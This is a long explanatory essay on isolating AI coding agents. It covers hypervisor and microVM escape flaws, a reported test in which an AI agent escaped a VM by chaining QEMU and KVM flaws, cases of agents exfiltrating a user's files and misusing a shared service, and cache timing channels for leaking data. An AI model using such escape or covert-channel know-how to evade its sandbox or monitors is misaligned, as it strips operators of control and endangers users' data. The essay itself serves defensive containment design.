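A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still controls only that VM. To escape, it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the devices the hypervisor simulates. Such flaws are harder to find than ordinary kernel flaws, but people have found them ever since they began looking, and 2026 brought several serious ones in the hypervisor built into Linux. How well a VM isolates a program depends largely on how much of the virtualization the processor handles rather than software.

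### Which instructions trap

A kernel is designed to control the whole machine. It sets memory limits, handles interrupts and operates the disk. A hypervisor has to make all of this appear to work for a guest kernel without letting it change the real settings. Running the guest's instructions directly on the processor, and stepping in only for the few that could affect those settings, is faster than simulating every instruction in software.

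In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg published a condition under which this works. Cooperative Computing Lab's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* gives the two definitions behind it. A sensitive instruction reads or changes settings that belong to the kernel. A privileged instruction traps if an ordinary program tries it, which means that the processor stops the program and gives control to whatever software is in charge. The condition is that every sensitive instruction must also be privileged:

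sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions

If a processor meets this condition, the hypervisor can run an entire guest, kernel included, as though it were an ordinary program. When the guest's kernel tries to change its memory limits, the instruction traps. The hypervisor determines what a real machine would have done, updates its record of the virtual machine and resumes the guest. Harmless instructions never trap, so they run at full speed.

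Intel's processors did not meet the condition for decades. Robin and Irvine (2000), in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, checked all of the Pentium's roughly 250 instructions and found 17 that were sensitive but did not trap. One of them returns the location of the processor's table of interrupt handlers. A guest kernel that used it would get the location of the real machine's table, because the hypervisor could not intervene to substitute the virtual one.

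Popek and Goldberg had proved only that their condition was sufficient, and engineers found ways to virtualize processors that didn't meet it. VMware's early products rewrote the guest's kernel code as it ran, while Xen required a modified guest kernel. In 2005 and 2006, Intel and AMD added a separate processor mode for guests, in which the hypervisor chooses which instructions and events return control to it. The processor now traps these reliably, so attackers mostly look for mistakes in how the hypervisor handles them.

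### How a guest's memory is mapped

Popek and Goldberg's model protected memory with two numbers, a starting point *l* and a size *b*. When a guest refers to address *a*, the processor checks that *a* is less than *b* and then uses the real address *a* + *l*, so the guest cannot reach memory outside its own range. If a guest starts at 10,000 and has 4,000 units of memory, its address 250 is real address 10,250, and a reference to address 4,000 traps.

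Modern processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and look each one up in two tables. The guest's kernel controls one table and the hypervisor controls the other. If a program asks for something on page 5, the guest's table might translate this to page 900, and the hypervisor's table might translate 900 to page 71,204 of the machine's actual memory. An agent that has taken over the guest's kernel can write anything in the guest's table, but the processor still passes every result through the hypervisor's. If that table has no entry for the page, the processor stops the request and hands control to the hypervisor.

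On Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM runs the guest on the processor and maintains the hypervisor's table. Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines, makes this much harder. Addresses then need three levels of translation, but the hardware supports only two, so KVM has to combine some of the tables in software and keep the result correct while the guest changes its own entries.

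### Why simulated devices are the weak side

The processor can check memory addresses, but a program on the host has to check whether a request to a virtual device, such as a disk, is valid. This program reads what the guest has written into shared memory, including the address and length of each block of data, and then uses the host's real disk or network. An agent with root privileges in the guest can choose all of these values, and one missing check may let it overwrite the host program's memory. People have to write separate checks by hand for each simulated device.

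General-purpose hypervisors simulate many devices. QEMU, the program that usually supplies them for KVM, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Much of it serves hardware a coding agent never uses, such as sound cards and USB ports. Simulated devices make up most of the code a guest can send data to, and therefore most of the attack surface.

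### Firecracker

Amazon built Firecracker to replace ordinary VMs in Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of customers' code. It still uses KVM, but replaces QEMU with a much smaller program. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* lists the devices Firecracker had when it was released in 2018.

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 in 2020 |
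| Simulated devices | Those of a full PC, old and new | A network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard |
| Main language | C | Rust, which prevents most memory errors |
| Start-up time | Usually several seconds for a full operating system | Under 125 milliseconds for a minimal Linux kernel |

The start-up times aren't strictly comparable, because a minimal kernel has less to do. Still, Firecracker is fast enough for an operator to give every task a new VM and delete it afterwards. Each VM adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead, and a server can create 150 per second. Firecracker can also limit each guest's disk and network traffic from outside the guest. It didn't support graphics processors at release, which ruled it out for some AI work but not for most coding.

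*Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) describes a system-call filter that restricts the Firecracker process and takes effect just before the guest's code starts. A guest that exploits a flaw in Firecracker's device code therefore gains control of a confined process and needs another flaw to take over the host. The filter does not protect against a flaw in KVM, because KVM runs in the host's kernel.

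A hypervisor's line count can understate the host's exposure to attack. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) describes an experiment that added a virtual security chip to Firecracker. The addition took 1,257 lines, about 2% of the code, but it passed the guest's requests to a separate program on the host, where a flaw could let the guest escape.

Amazon's own additions have had the same effect. In 2020 Firecracker had no PCI bus, the standard connection for devices in a PC. Later versions added one, and in April 2026 Amazon disclosed a memory error in the new code. According to *CVE-2026-5747* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a guest with root privileges might crash its Firecracker process or, under additional conditions, run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the error.

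MicroVMs are now the usual boundary for agents in the cloud, and the sandbox providers E2B and Vercel both use them. They are less common on developers' own machines. Prasakis notes that the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build all rely on the host's operating system instead. In his informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in any sandbox.

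### The record of escapes

In 2007 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, sent random instructions and device requests to several VM products, including VMware and QEMU. None of them withstood the test. The table shows some of the more important flaws reported since.

| Date | Component that failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 (VENOM) | QEMU's simulated floppy drive | A guest could crash its VM and possibly run code on the host |
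| March 2025 | Mainly VMware's links between guest and host | Attackers were already using the flaws when the fixes came out |
| May 2025 | ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for servers | A contestant escaped at the Pwn2Own hacking contest and won $150,000 |
| July 2026 (Januscape) | KVM | A guest could gain root privileges on the host |
| August 2026 (Zapscape) | KVM's memory mapping | A guest could take over the host |
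| October 2026 | KVM, in a Firecracker sandbox run by Vercel | A researcher gained root privileges on the host |

VENOM illustrates the risk of keeping old features. The faulty code dated from 2004, when floppy disks were already disappearing, and in QEMU and Xen it stayed active even if an administrator had removed the virtual drive. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used it. The VMware flaws of March 2025 are more worrying because criminals or spies found them first. To use them, an attacker needed administrator rights inside the guest, which operators often give to agents to let them install software.

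The 2026 flaws were mostly in KVM, so removing simulated devices would not have fixed them. Google paid $250,000 for the Januscape flaw, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). That is nearly twice the maximum it had offered for an attack on the Linux kernel from inside the system. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) says the flaw was 16 years old and that no attacks were known. Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026) adds that it affects only nested virtualization on Intel and AMD processors, and that the published code crashes the host instead of taking it over. Few agents need to run VMs of their own, so most operators can switch nested virtualization off.

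Hyunwoo Kim, who found Zapscape, published it a month later. *Zapscape* (Fikar) dates the flaw to 2020. On 19 October, *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported a fix for another KVM escape. PwnEscape may be the flaw that the researcher had used against Vercel, since the fix came only two weeks after that escape became public, so it would be unsafe to count them as two.

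### An agent against QEMU and Firecracker

In a Trail of Bits test in August 2026, one model attacked one developer's machine. The agent froze the host once and then escaped twice, despite updates between the attacks. It caused the freeze by exploiting Januscape, a flaw for which Google had paid $250,000. The agent built that attack in about an hour, though the attack was unreliable.

The agent's last escape combined one flaw in QEMU, two in KVM and one in the network library. The agent also found four flaws that it didn't use. Ordinary precautions blocked two of these. The engineer had turned off the VM's display, which made one QEMU flaw unreachable, and AppArmor blocked an attack through the host's printing service.

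Several features of the test make it a poor guide to a well-run data centre. The engineer used Debian 12, an older version of Linux that lacked some of the fixes. This made the first of the two escapes possible. It also helped the agent at the end, because the newest kernel already fixed one of the four flaws, and the agent would have needed a substitute for that flaw. The agent also started outside the VM, so it may have learned things about the host that a confined agent would have to work out for itself. The disabled processor protections probably made no difference, since the agent tried to exploit their absence and failed.

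The freeze is also a weak example of an escape, since the agent never read the file it was after. The engineer counted it anyway because he was sure the agent would have succeeded with more revision.

The agent froze the Firecracker host but did not escape the virtual machine. This is encouraging, but only one model was tested, and a human succeeded soon afterwards. On 18 August Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to anyone who could break its sandbox, which runs code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, reported that the researcher Paulos Yibelo had gained root access to the physical server from inside the guest, and that Vercel had confirmed the flaw and paid him $50,000, the most it offered for one report.

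When Antipov wrote, nobody had published the technical details, so it was unclear which versions were vulnerable or whether the attack needed a particular processor. Vercel had not reported any real attacks. But Yibelo's escape defeated the microVM, which was the main boundary in Vercel's design. The container inside the microVM was only an extra layer.

A microVM only isolates code from the host, so Vercel also restricts the code's network access. Its firewall intercepts outgoing connections outside the VM, where the code can't change it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*. If the code escaped and gained root on the host, the firewall would be at risk too.

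### Twenty years of shared servers

The best evidence that hypervisors isolate code well comes from cloud computing, where anyone with a payment card can run code on the same hardware as a stranger's. Amazon began renting out VMs in 2006, and by 2020 its Lambda service alone was handling trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers. Yet there is no well-known case of a criminal using a hypervisor flaw to get from one customer's VM to another's on a major public cloud.

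This record shows that VMs are good enough against the attackers cloud companies have faced. It also suggests that a careful operator can fix flaws before they do much harm. Large providers remove features they don't need, can install a fix across their servers before the public learns of the flaw, and employ people to investigate crashes. An ordinary user running QEMU on a laptop has little of this protection.

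But the number of requests is almost no evidence of how hard a hypervisor is to break, since nearly all of them come from customers who aren't trying to break it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many serious attempts there have been. Even if 100 skilled and independent attempts had all failed, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3%. Most criminals probably never tried, because stealing a customer's password is far cheaper than finding a flaw worth $250,000.

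The Januscape flaw was in KVM from 2010 to 2026, while cloud companies were running enormous numbers of VMs on it. Their good security record over those years therefore depended partly on nobody finding the flaw, or at least on nobody being caught using it. An agent that can search the source code for hours at little cost makes every remaining flaw more likely to be found.

### A second virtual machine as gatekeeper

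If an agent may take over its own VM, and perhaps the host, the operator needs to keep passwords, rules and logs somewhere else. Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, pairs each agent's VM with a second VM that handles all of the agent's contact with the outside. The agent's VM can reach storage and the network only through a virtual file system and a virtual connection that the Airlock VM operates.

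The Airlock VM runs the OpenShell supervisor, which approves connections and replaces the agent's fake passwords with real ones. It also checks every file request against the user's policy. These checks still apply if the agent takes over its own kernel, because the kernel's only route out is through the Airlock VM.

The design also protects against a compromised host. It uses the confidential computing feature of Arm processors, in which a small layer of firmware controls the memory tables of protected VMs, so the host's kernel can't read their memory. A flaw like Januscape would not, by itself, expose the passwords in the Airlock VM. An agent that reached the host might still get onto the network, and in that case Abdollahi and colleagues promise only that it would not have the user's credentials.

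Airlock also sends its log to a remote ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Airlock holds each new encrypted web connection until the ledger has recorded it. If the agent takes over the Airlock VM as well, it can't rewrite existing ledger entries, although it may be able to hide the last few seconds of file activity.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much Airlock and the ledger slow an agent by running OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each. An average task took 85.7 seconds in a single protected VM, 91.4 with Airlock and 95.0 with the ledger as well, an increase of about 11% overall. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, so the overall figure understates the slowdown on the machine itself, where work took 33% longer. The connection between the two VMs had a maximum speed 51% to 70% lower than a connection within one VM. Most file operations slowed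 by no more than 14%, but when a program had to save each small write to disk before continuing, it took 2.5 times as long.

These figures are approximate. No commercial processor with the Arm feature was available, so the researchers used a small development board that imitated it in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. No version exists yet for Intel and AMD processors, which most cloud servers use.

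The evaluation also measured speed rather than resistance to attack, so the security argument rests on the design and its assumptions. Airlock adds or changes only about 12,600 lines of code, but the Airlock VM contains a complete Linux kernel, and its programs that answer the agent's requests must handle hostile input correctly. An agent that exploited a flaw in one of them would control the software meant to restrict it. The processor must also keep the two VMs' data apart, and leaks through timing remain possible. Given the same list of approved destinations, Airlock would have recorded the connection in Anthropic's malicious-file case but still allowed it.

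## Capability systems and formally verified kernels

Containers, microVMs and Airlock all depend on a Linux kernel, which is too large for anyone to verify. Researchers have worked for decades on two ways to reduce that dependence. Capability systems give each program only the access it needs, and verified kernels keep the trusted code small enough to prove correct. The seL4 kernel combines the two and is the best evidence that containment is an engineering problem.

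### Tokens instead of permission lists

A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object, such as a file, and grants specific rights to it. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in the design of a hypothetical operating system. Their system keeps a list of capabilities for each running job. To write to a file, a program specifies an item on its list, say item 3, and the system checks that item 3 includes the right to write. Only the system can edit the list, so the program can't forge an entry. The program also has no way to refer to an object that isn't on the list. If it starts another job, it can pass on its capabilities only with the same rights or fewer.

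Most operating systems attach a permission list to each file instead. A program can ask for any file by name, and the system checks whether the user who started the program may open it. The program can therefore access nearly everything its user can, which security researchers call ambient authority. For the agent that repairs a sales script, this would include the user's email and saved passwords. A capability system could start the same agent with only the rights to read the configuration file and change the script.

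*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that capabilities differ from permission lists in ways that textbooks often miss. Textbooks often treat the two as equivalent because both can be drawn as a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where permission lists store the columns and capabilities store the rows. The paper objects that this view ignores how rights change as programs run. It also points out that a permission list needs a separate system of names, whereas a capability is both the name and the permission.

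### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) shows what can go wrong when names and permissions are separate. Its "nearly true story" took place in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a system folder that also held the company's billing file. The compiler recorded usage statistics in another file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that folder. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

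It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. Refusing to write to any file in the system folder would have blocked users who had good reason to write there. A check for the billing file's name would have required updating the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

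In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who isn't allowed to change the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't supply one. The compiler uses whichever capability fits the task and doesn't have to check anyone's permissions.

Any service that agents share can become a confused deputy if it has more access than they do, as happened with the package service that OpenAI's agents misused in 2026. Capabilities prevent this only if the service uses its callers' tokens when acting for them. A download service that uses its own network access to fetch any address a caller supplies is still a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler was.

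### Confinement in KeyKOS and EROS

Hardy's company, Key Logic, developed KeyKOS, an operating system in which programs reach everything through capabilities. Critics objected that programs able to hand out capabilities would spread access beyond anyone's control. Miller and colleagues answer that a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already contact. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs, neither group can create one. An operator could use this rule to keep agents from coordinating, provided the agents also share no service where one can leave data for another.

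An operator can also revoke access granted through a capability. To do this, the operator gives the agent a capability for a small forwarding program that relays its requests to a database, rather than a capability for the database itself. The operator can shut off the forwarder at any time, which ends access for the agent and for any program to which it has passed the capability.

In the 1990s Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues redesigned KeyKOS as EROS. A user of EROS could run a program without trusting it, because a system component called a constructor examined the program's initial capabilities before starting it. The constructor classed the program as confined if those capabilities gave it no way to send data to anyone except the user who had requested the program. A read-only folder might contain a capability that allows writing, so EROS had "weak" capabilities. Any capability a program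 obtained through a weak one also became weak and read-only.

In 2000 Shapiro and Sam Weber proved, for a mathematical model of EROS, that the constructor's test was enough to guarantee confinement. The proof did not cover the code, so a programming error in EROS could still have let a confined program out. In a 2004 talk, *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro listed the mechanism as verified but said that the implementation "is not (and won't be)".

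### Why mainstream systems kept permission lists

Existing software was a greater obstacle to capability systems than speed. *EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999) found that the system's basic operations took about as long as similar ones in Linux. Theodore Ts'o liked the security benefits of capabilities, but in *Re: Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture* (1999) he told fellow Linux developers that capabilities end any hope of compatibility with POSIX, the standard that defines how Unix programs make requests to the operating system. Even the call to open a file would need an extra argument, and every program would have needed changes. EROS also required a new network stack, which is normally larger than the rest of the operating system, according to *Re: Windows 2000 declared secure*, a 2002 mailing-list post.

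Later designers added capabilities to existing systems instead of replacing them. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a version for FreeBSD, an operating system similar to Linux. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then enters a "capability mode" that neither it nor any program it starts can leave. From then on it can't open anything by its global name, but it can still use what it holds, including files inside a folder it has already opened. About 60 rights control what it may do with each item.

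Adopting Capsicum can take little work. Its developers confined tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, by changing about ten lines of code. The Chromium web browser needed about 100, whereas one of its sandboxes for another operating system required 22,000 lines. But each program's developer has to make these changes, because an unmodified program will usually fail in capability mode as soon as it tries to open a file by name. A coding agent runs hundreds of unmodified programs, so Capsicum is better suited to the services around an agent than to the agent's own workspace.

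CHERI extends the idea to the processor. Programs normally refer to memory with plain numbers, and many attacks work by making a program use the wrong one. A CHERI processor replaces these numbers with capabilities, which specify the range of memory the program may use and how it may use it. A hidden tag marks each capability as genuine, and the processor removes the tag if software tampers with the capability. Neumann and Watson (2010), in *Capabilities Revisited*, planned from the start for old and new code to run side by side, because capabilities had seen little use in general-purpose computing. In 2020 Microsoft estimated that CHERI, with other defences, would have blocked at least two-thirds of the memory errors reported to it the previous year. Arm released a prototype CHERI processor, Morello, in 2022, but ordinary servers still lack CHERI.

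WebAssembly, a portable program format, uses capabilities in its system interface, WASI. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls itself and can use only the functions its host supplies. With WASI, the host also decides which folders the program can access. Developers have to compile programs for WebAssembly, and much existing software needs changes to run there. Isolation depends on the runtime that executes the program working correctly. In 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, fixed a compiler error that could have let a program read and write memory outside its sandbox.

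### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 was the first general-purpose kernel with a proof that its code was correct, which EROS and Capsicum both lacked. It is a microkernel, which means it handles only memory, scheduling and messages between programs, and leaves file systems and device drivers to ordinary programs. It has six system calls, and a program needs a capability to use any of them except the one that gives up its turn on the processor.

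The team, based at the Australian research centre NICTA, completed the main proof in 2009. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe it together with the later ones. It connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each request should do, the detailed design states how, and the C code is what programmers wrote. The proof shows that each version does only what the one above it allows:

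behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof. Later work extended the proof to the compiled kernel, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and an attacker cannot take control of it with a malformed request. This rules out the kind of error behind most of the Linux kernel escapes. Testing alone would not have ruled out such errors. Student projects and work on another version of the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed 144 more.

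A kernel can follow its specification perfectly and still be insecure if the specification allows too much. The team therefore proved further properties of the specification, which carry over to the code. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* covers two of them. Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. Authority confinement means that its access can't grow beyond a stated policy. Let *p* be the policy, *s* the state of the system before a kernel operation and *s′* the state after it. The theorem says:

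if the access in *s* is within *p*, then the access in *s′* is within *p*

Because this holds for every operation, it holds however many operations the program performs and whatever code it runs, so an adaptive agent gains nothing by trying again. However, the policy must prevent the untrusted program from controlling programs outside its own group, and it must grant no right to pass capabilities between groups.

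Confidentiality was harder to prove because, as Schneider's conditions imply, nobody can detect a leak by looking at one run. The proof compares two possible states that look the same to a program and to whichever program is running, but may otherwise differ. If the policy forbids a flow of information to the first program, the states must still look the same to it after the next step. To make this true, the team had to change the scheduler, whose choices could have revealed what other programs were doing. It now rotates between groups of programs in a fixed order.

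| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code matches the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality, including changes to the kernel and earlier proofs | 3.4 |
| Extending the proof to the compiled kernel | 2 |

seL4 met Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough for people to analyse completely, but its proofs and specifications were much longer than the kernel itself. By 2014 the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the proofs and specifications had 480,000.

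### What the proofs assume

Klein and colleagues write that the "corpses of security proofs" litter the history of their field. A proof can fail because its logic is wrong, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the proved property doesn't mean what people thought. Isabelle/HOL makes logical errors very unlikely, so the assumptions deserve more attention.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
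|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as documented | A hardware fault could break any rule the kernel enforces |
| The 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hand-written assembly and the cache management are correct | The kernel could enter a state that the proofs don't cover |
| The system's configuration matches the intended policy | The kernel would correctly enforce the wrong permissions |
| Devices can't write directly to memory | A program that controls a device could overwrite the kernel |
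| For confidentiality, all interrupts except the timer's are off | A program could learn about activity in another group |

The confidentiality proof also leaves out time and processor caches, so it doesn't exclude leaks through timing.

These assumptions suit a fixed device better than a cloud server. Disks, network cards and graphics processors normally write directly to memory because it is much faster than passing data through the main processor. Processors have hardware to restrict this access, but in 2014 the version of seL4 that used Intel's restriction hardware was unverified, and the multicore version was still experimental. Researchers have since extended the correctness proof to more types of processor, including 64-bit Intel chips.

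Configuration errors are the most likely to matter for agents, because operators often change an agent's permissions. The seL4 team developed a language for listing every object and capability a system should start with, and a program that sets up the system from that list. They proved the program's design correct, but as of 2014 they had not yet proved its code correct. The operator still has to decide what belongs on the list.

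### The HACMS red-team test

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested seL4 against human attackers in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hacking. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved parts of its mission computer onto seL4. The camera software ran on Linux in a VM, separate from the systems the helicopter needed to fly safely.

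In 2015 a red team of professional hackers started with access to the camera's VM. They had six weeks and knew far more about the computer than a real attacker could expect to. They could disrupt the camera software, but they did not break out of the VM or interfere with flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while attacks came from the camera software and from malware on a maintenance USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

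The Trail of Bits agent escaped from an ordinary VM in about twelve hours, much less than the six weeks here, although it probably tried more approaches per hour. A failed attack proves little by itself, but this failure agreed with a proof, which gives a reason to expect other attackers to fail at the same boundary.

The helicopter was also easier to protect than a coding agent's computer. Its designers knew in advance which components had to exchange data and could block everything else. The camera did not need to install packages or browse the web. Much of the benefit came from dividing the helicopter's computer into parts with few connections between them, which an operator can do without a verified kernel.

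### The cost of verifying larger systems

Klein and colleagues put the cost of developing and formally verifying seL4 at $362 per line of code. They estimated that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line, because its developers could reuse the tools and methods. The industry rule of thumb for the second-highest level of security certification was about $1,000 per line, although even the highest level doesn't require a formal link between code and design.

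If the cost per line stayed the same, verifying the larger systems that contain agents today would cost roughly this much:

| Software | Lines of code | Cost at $127 per line | Cost at $362 per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | $6 million | $18 million |
| QEMU | 1.4 million | $178 million | $507 million |
| Linux kernel, with all drivers | 40 million | $5 billion | $14 billion |

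These figures are probably too low for the larger programs, because more code means more interactions to reason about. The developers would also have to keep the proofs up to date. On seL4, a small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.

Most projects on verified hypervisors therefore prove only a small core correct. In 2016 researchers at Yale presented CertiKOS, a verified kernel of about 6,500 lines that runs on several processor cores and can host Linux as a guest. In 2021 a team at Columbia University published SeKVM, which divides KVM on Arm processors into a verified core of about 3,800 lines and a much larger part that nobody has to trust with the guests' data. An agent that exploited a flaw in the larger part might take over the host's Linux system, but the core would still stop it from reading other VMs' memory. In December 2025 Amazon announced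 a similar component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, for its cloud hypervisor.

Designing a kernel that a computer can verify largely by itself also saves money. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues did this in *Hyperkernel* with a small kernel based on a Unix-like teaching system. They removed unlimited loops and recursion from its interface, which let automated tools do most of the proof. Developers have to give up features that don't fit this restriction.

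AI has made much more ambitious proofs practical. By 2026 AI agents could write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics within days, and had started proving properties of software. Early that year Kim Morrison, who works on the proof language Lean, used Claude to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Operators don't need to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow.

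The seL4 figures suggest how much work this could save. Of the 20.5 person-years spent on the correctness proof, about half a year went into writing the two specifications, nine years into tools and frameworks, many of them reusable, and eleven into the proof itself. If AI did nearly all of the proof, the human work on a new kernel of the same size would be reduced to designing it, writing the specification and checking that the specification describes the intended behavior.

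Machine-written proof could therefore make verification routine for components of up to perhaps tens of thousands of lines. Firecracker's device code would be a sensible target. Linux would be harder to verify because it has no complete specification to prove it against. AI could write one, but people would still have to decide whether it described a secure system, and a specification of everything Linux does would be too long for them to check properly. The seL4 team also changed their kernel repeatedly to make the proof easier, which Linux's developers can't do without breaking programs that depend on it.

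### A correct kernel can enforce too much access

In the Trail of Bits test, a proof of KVM's code could have ruled out two of the flaws the agent used in its last escape. The others were in QEMU and the network library. On a verified kernel such as seL4, these could run as separate programs with a few capabilities each, so an agent that took over the network library could access network traffic but not the user's files. This supports the optimists' claim that engineers can build much stronger boundaries than the ones that failed in 2026.

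But it would have made no difference when Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account, because every step used access Claude was allowed. If Claude had been running on seL4, all of the kernel's theorems would have remained true during the theft. A capability limited to the user's own account would have blocked the upload. Capabilities make such a limit easier to express, but someone has to realise that it is necessary.

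Granting only the necessary access is difficult for general-purpose agents, because nobody knows in advance which files and services a task will require. If an operator grants too little, the agent can't finish its work. Some new designs therefore add a layer that decides what access to grant as the agent works. In *AgenticOS* (2026), this layer interprets the agent's stated intentions, enforces the policy and manages the capability tokens. The layer's trusted code is more complex than the small kernel beneath it. *AgenticOS* proposes dividing this code into isolated parts and formally verifying the most important ones, which would apply seL4's approach to the policy layer.

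*Conflux* (2026) offers a proof that an agent's authority stays confined if the system correctly records where the material behind each request came from. The paper calls this its most contestable assumption and describes a case in which it fails. Its benchmarks have so far tested only actions that read data, so they don't show whether Conflux stops attacks. A verified kernel can't supply the record the proof depends on, because it can detect which capability an agent used but not whether the agent was following its user's instructions or those in a file it had just read.

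## Leaks through timing and shared hardware

The seL4 proofs don't cover timing, so even a verified kernel may let one program pass information to another by affecting how fast the other runs. This is one form of what Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called the confinement problem. The problem is to let a customer run somebody else's program on private data without the program sending that data to anyone but the customer. Lampson pointed out that a leak, unlike poor work, usually leaves no evidence in the program's output.

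Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Claude used a legitimate channel when it uploaded a user's files to an attacker through an approved destination. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. A program can vary the load it puts on a machine, for example, and another program can notice the machine speeding up and slowing down. (Later writers often call storage channels covert too, and call the rest timing channels.)

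A program that could not make any requests, even to the operating system, would be confined but nearly useless. Lampson suggested that the system make a program's visible effects match a pattern chosen by the customer, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Because this could take a lot of computing resources, he offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded two years later that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

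*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, which makes them hard to remove.

### How a shared cache carries a signal

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are smaller and much faster than main memory. Programs that take turns on a core share that core's caches, and programs on different cores often share a larger one. When one program loads data, it may push another program's data out of the cache. The second program can then measure that its own data takes longer to arrive, though it can't read what the first one loaded. If the first program sometimes fills the cache and sometimes leaves it alone, the second can interpret the difference in delay as ones and zeros.

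Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, distinguish this arrangement, in which both programs cooperate, from a side channel, in which a victim program leaks information just by working normally. For instance, encryption software may use memory in a pattern that depends on its key. Side channels are harder to exploit because the victim does nothing to help and other programs add noise, but they still work in real clouds. Zhao and Fletcher (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, attacked vulnerable signing software in another container on Google Cloud Run. They recovered a median of 81% of the bits of the secret numbers the software used to make signatures, in 19 seconds on average.

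### Capacity multiplied by time

The capacity of a channel is the number of bits per second it can carry reliably. *BandwidthBreach* (2023) calculates it from the raw speed *s* and the share of bits that arrive wrong, *e*:

capacity = *s* × (1 − H(*e*)), where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

If half the bits are wrong, the receiver learns nothing from them, and the capacity is zero. A comparison in *Osiris* (2021) includes a cache channel with a raw speed of 600 kilobits per second and an error rate of 1%. H(0.01) is about 0.08, so errors reduce the capacity by about 8%, to about 550 kilobits per second.

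A channel can leak at most its capacity multiplied by the time available. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 4 minutes and 16 seconds to leak.

That channel would have been borderline by the US military's standard of the 1980s. The Department of Defense (1985) published criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. In its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, more than 100 bits per second counts as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. The chapter also recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. These limits make sense for documents, since a page of 3,000 characters would take nearly seven hours to leak at 1 bit per second, but they give little protection to keys, which are much shorter.

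Channels on cloud computers have been far faster. *Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice, Weber and colleagues, 2017) sent about 360 kilobits per second without errors between two VMs on Amazon's cloud. *BandwidthBreach* reached about 10 megabits per second on a desktop processor in the laboratory.

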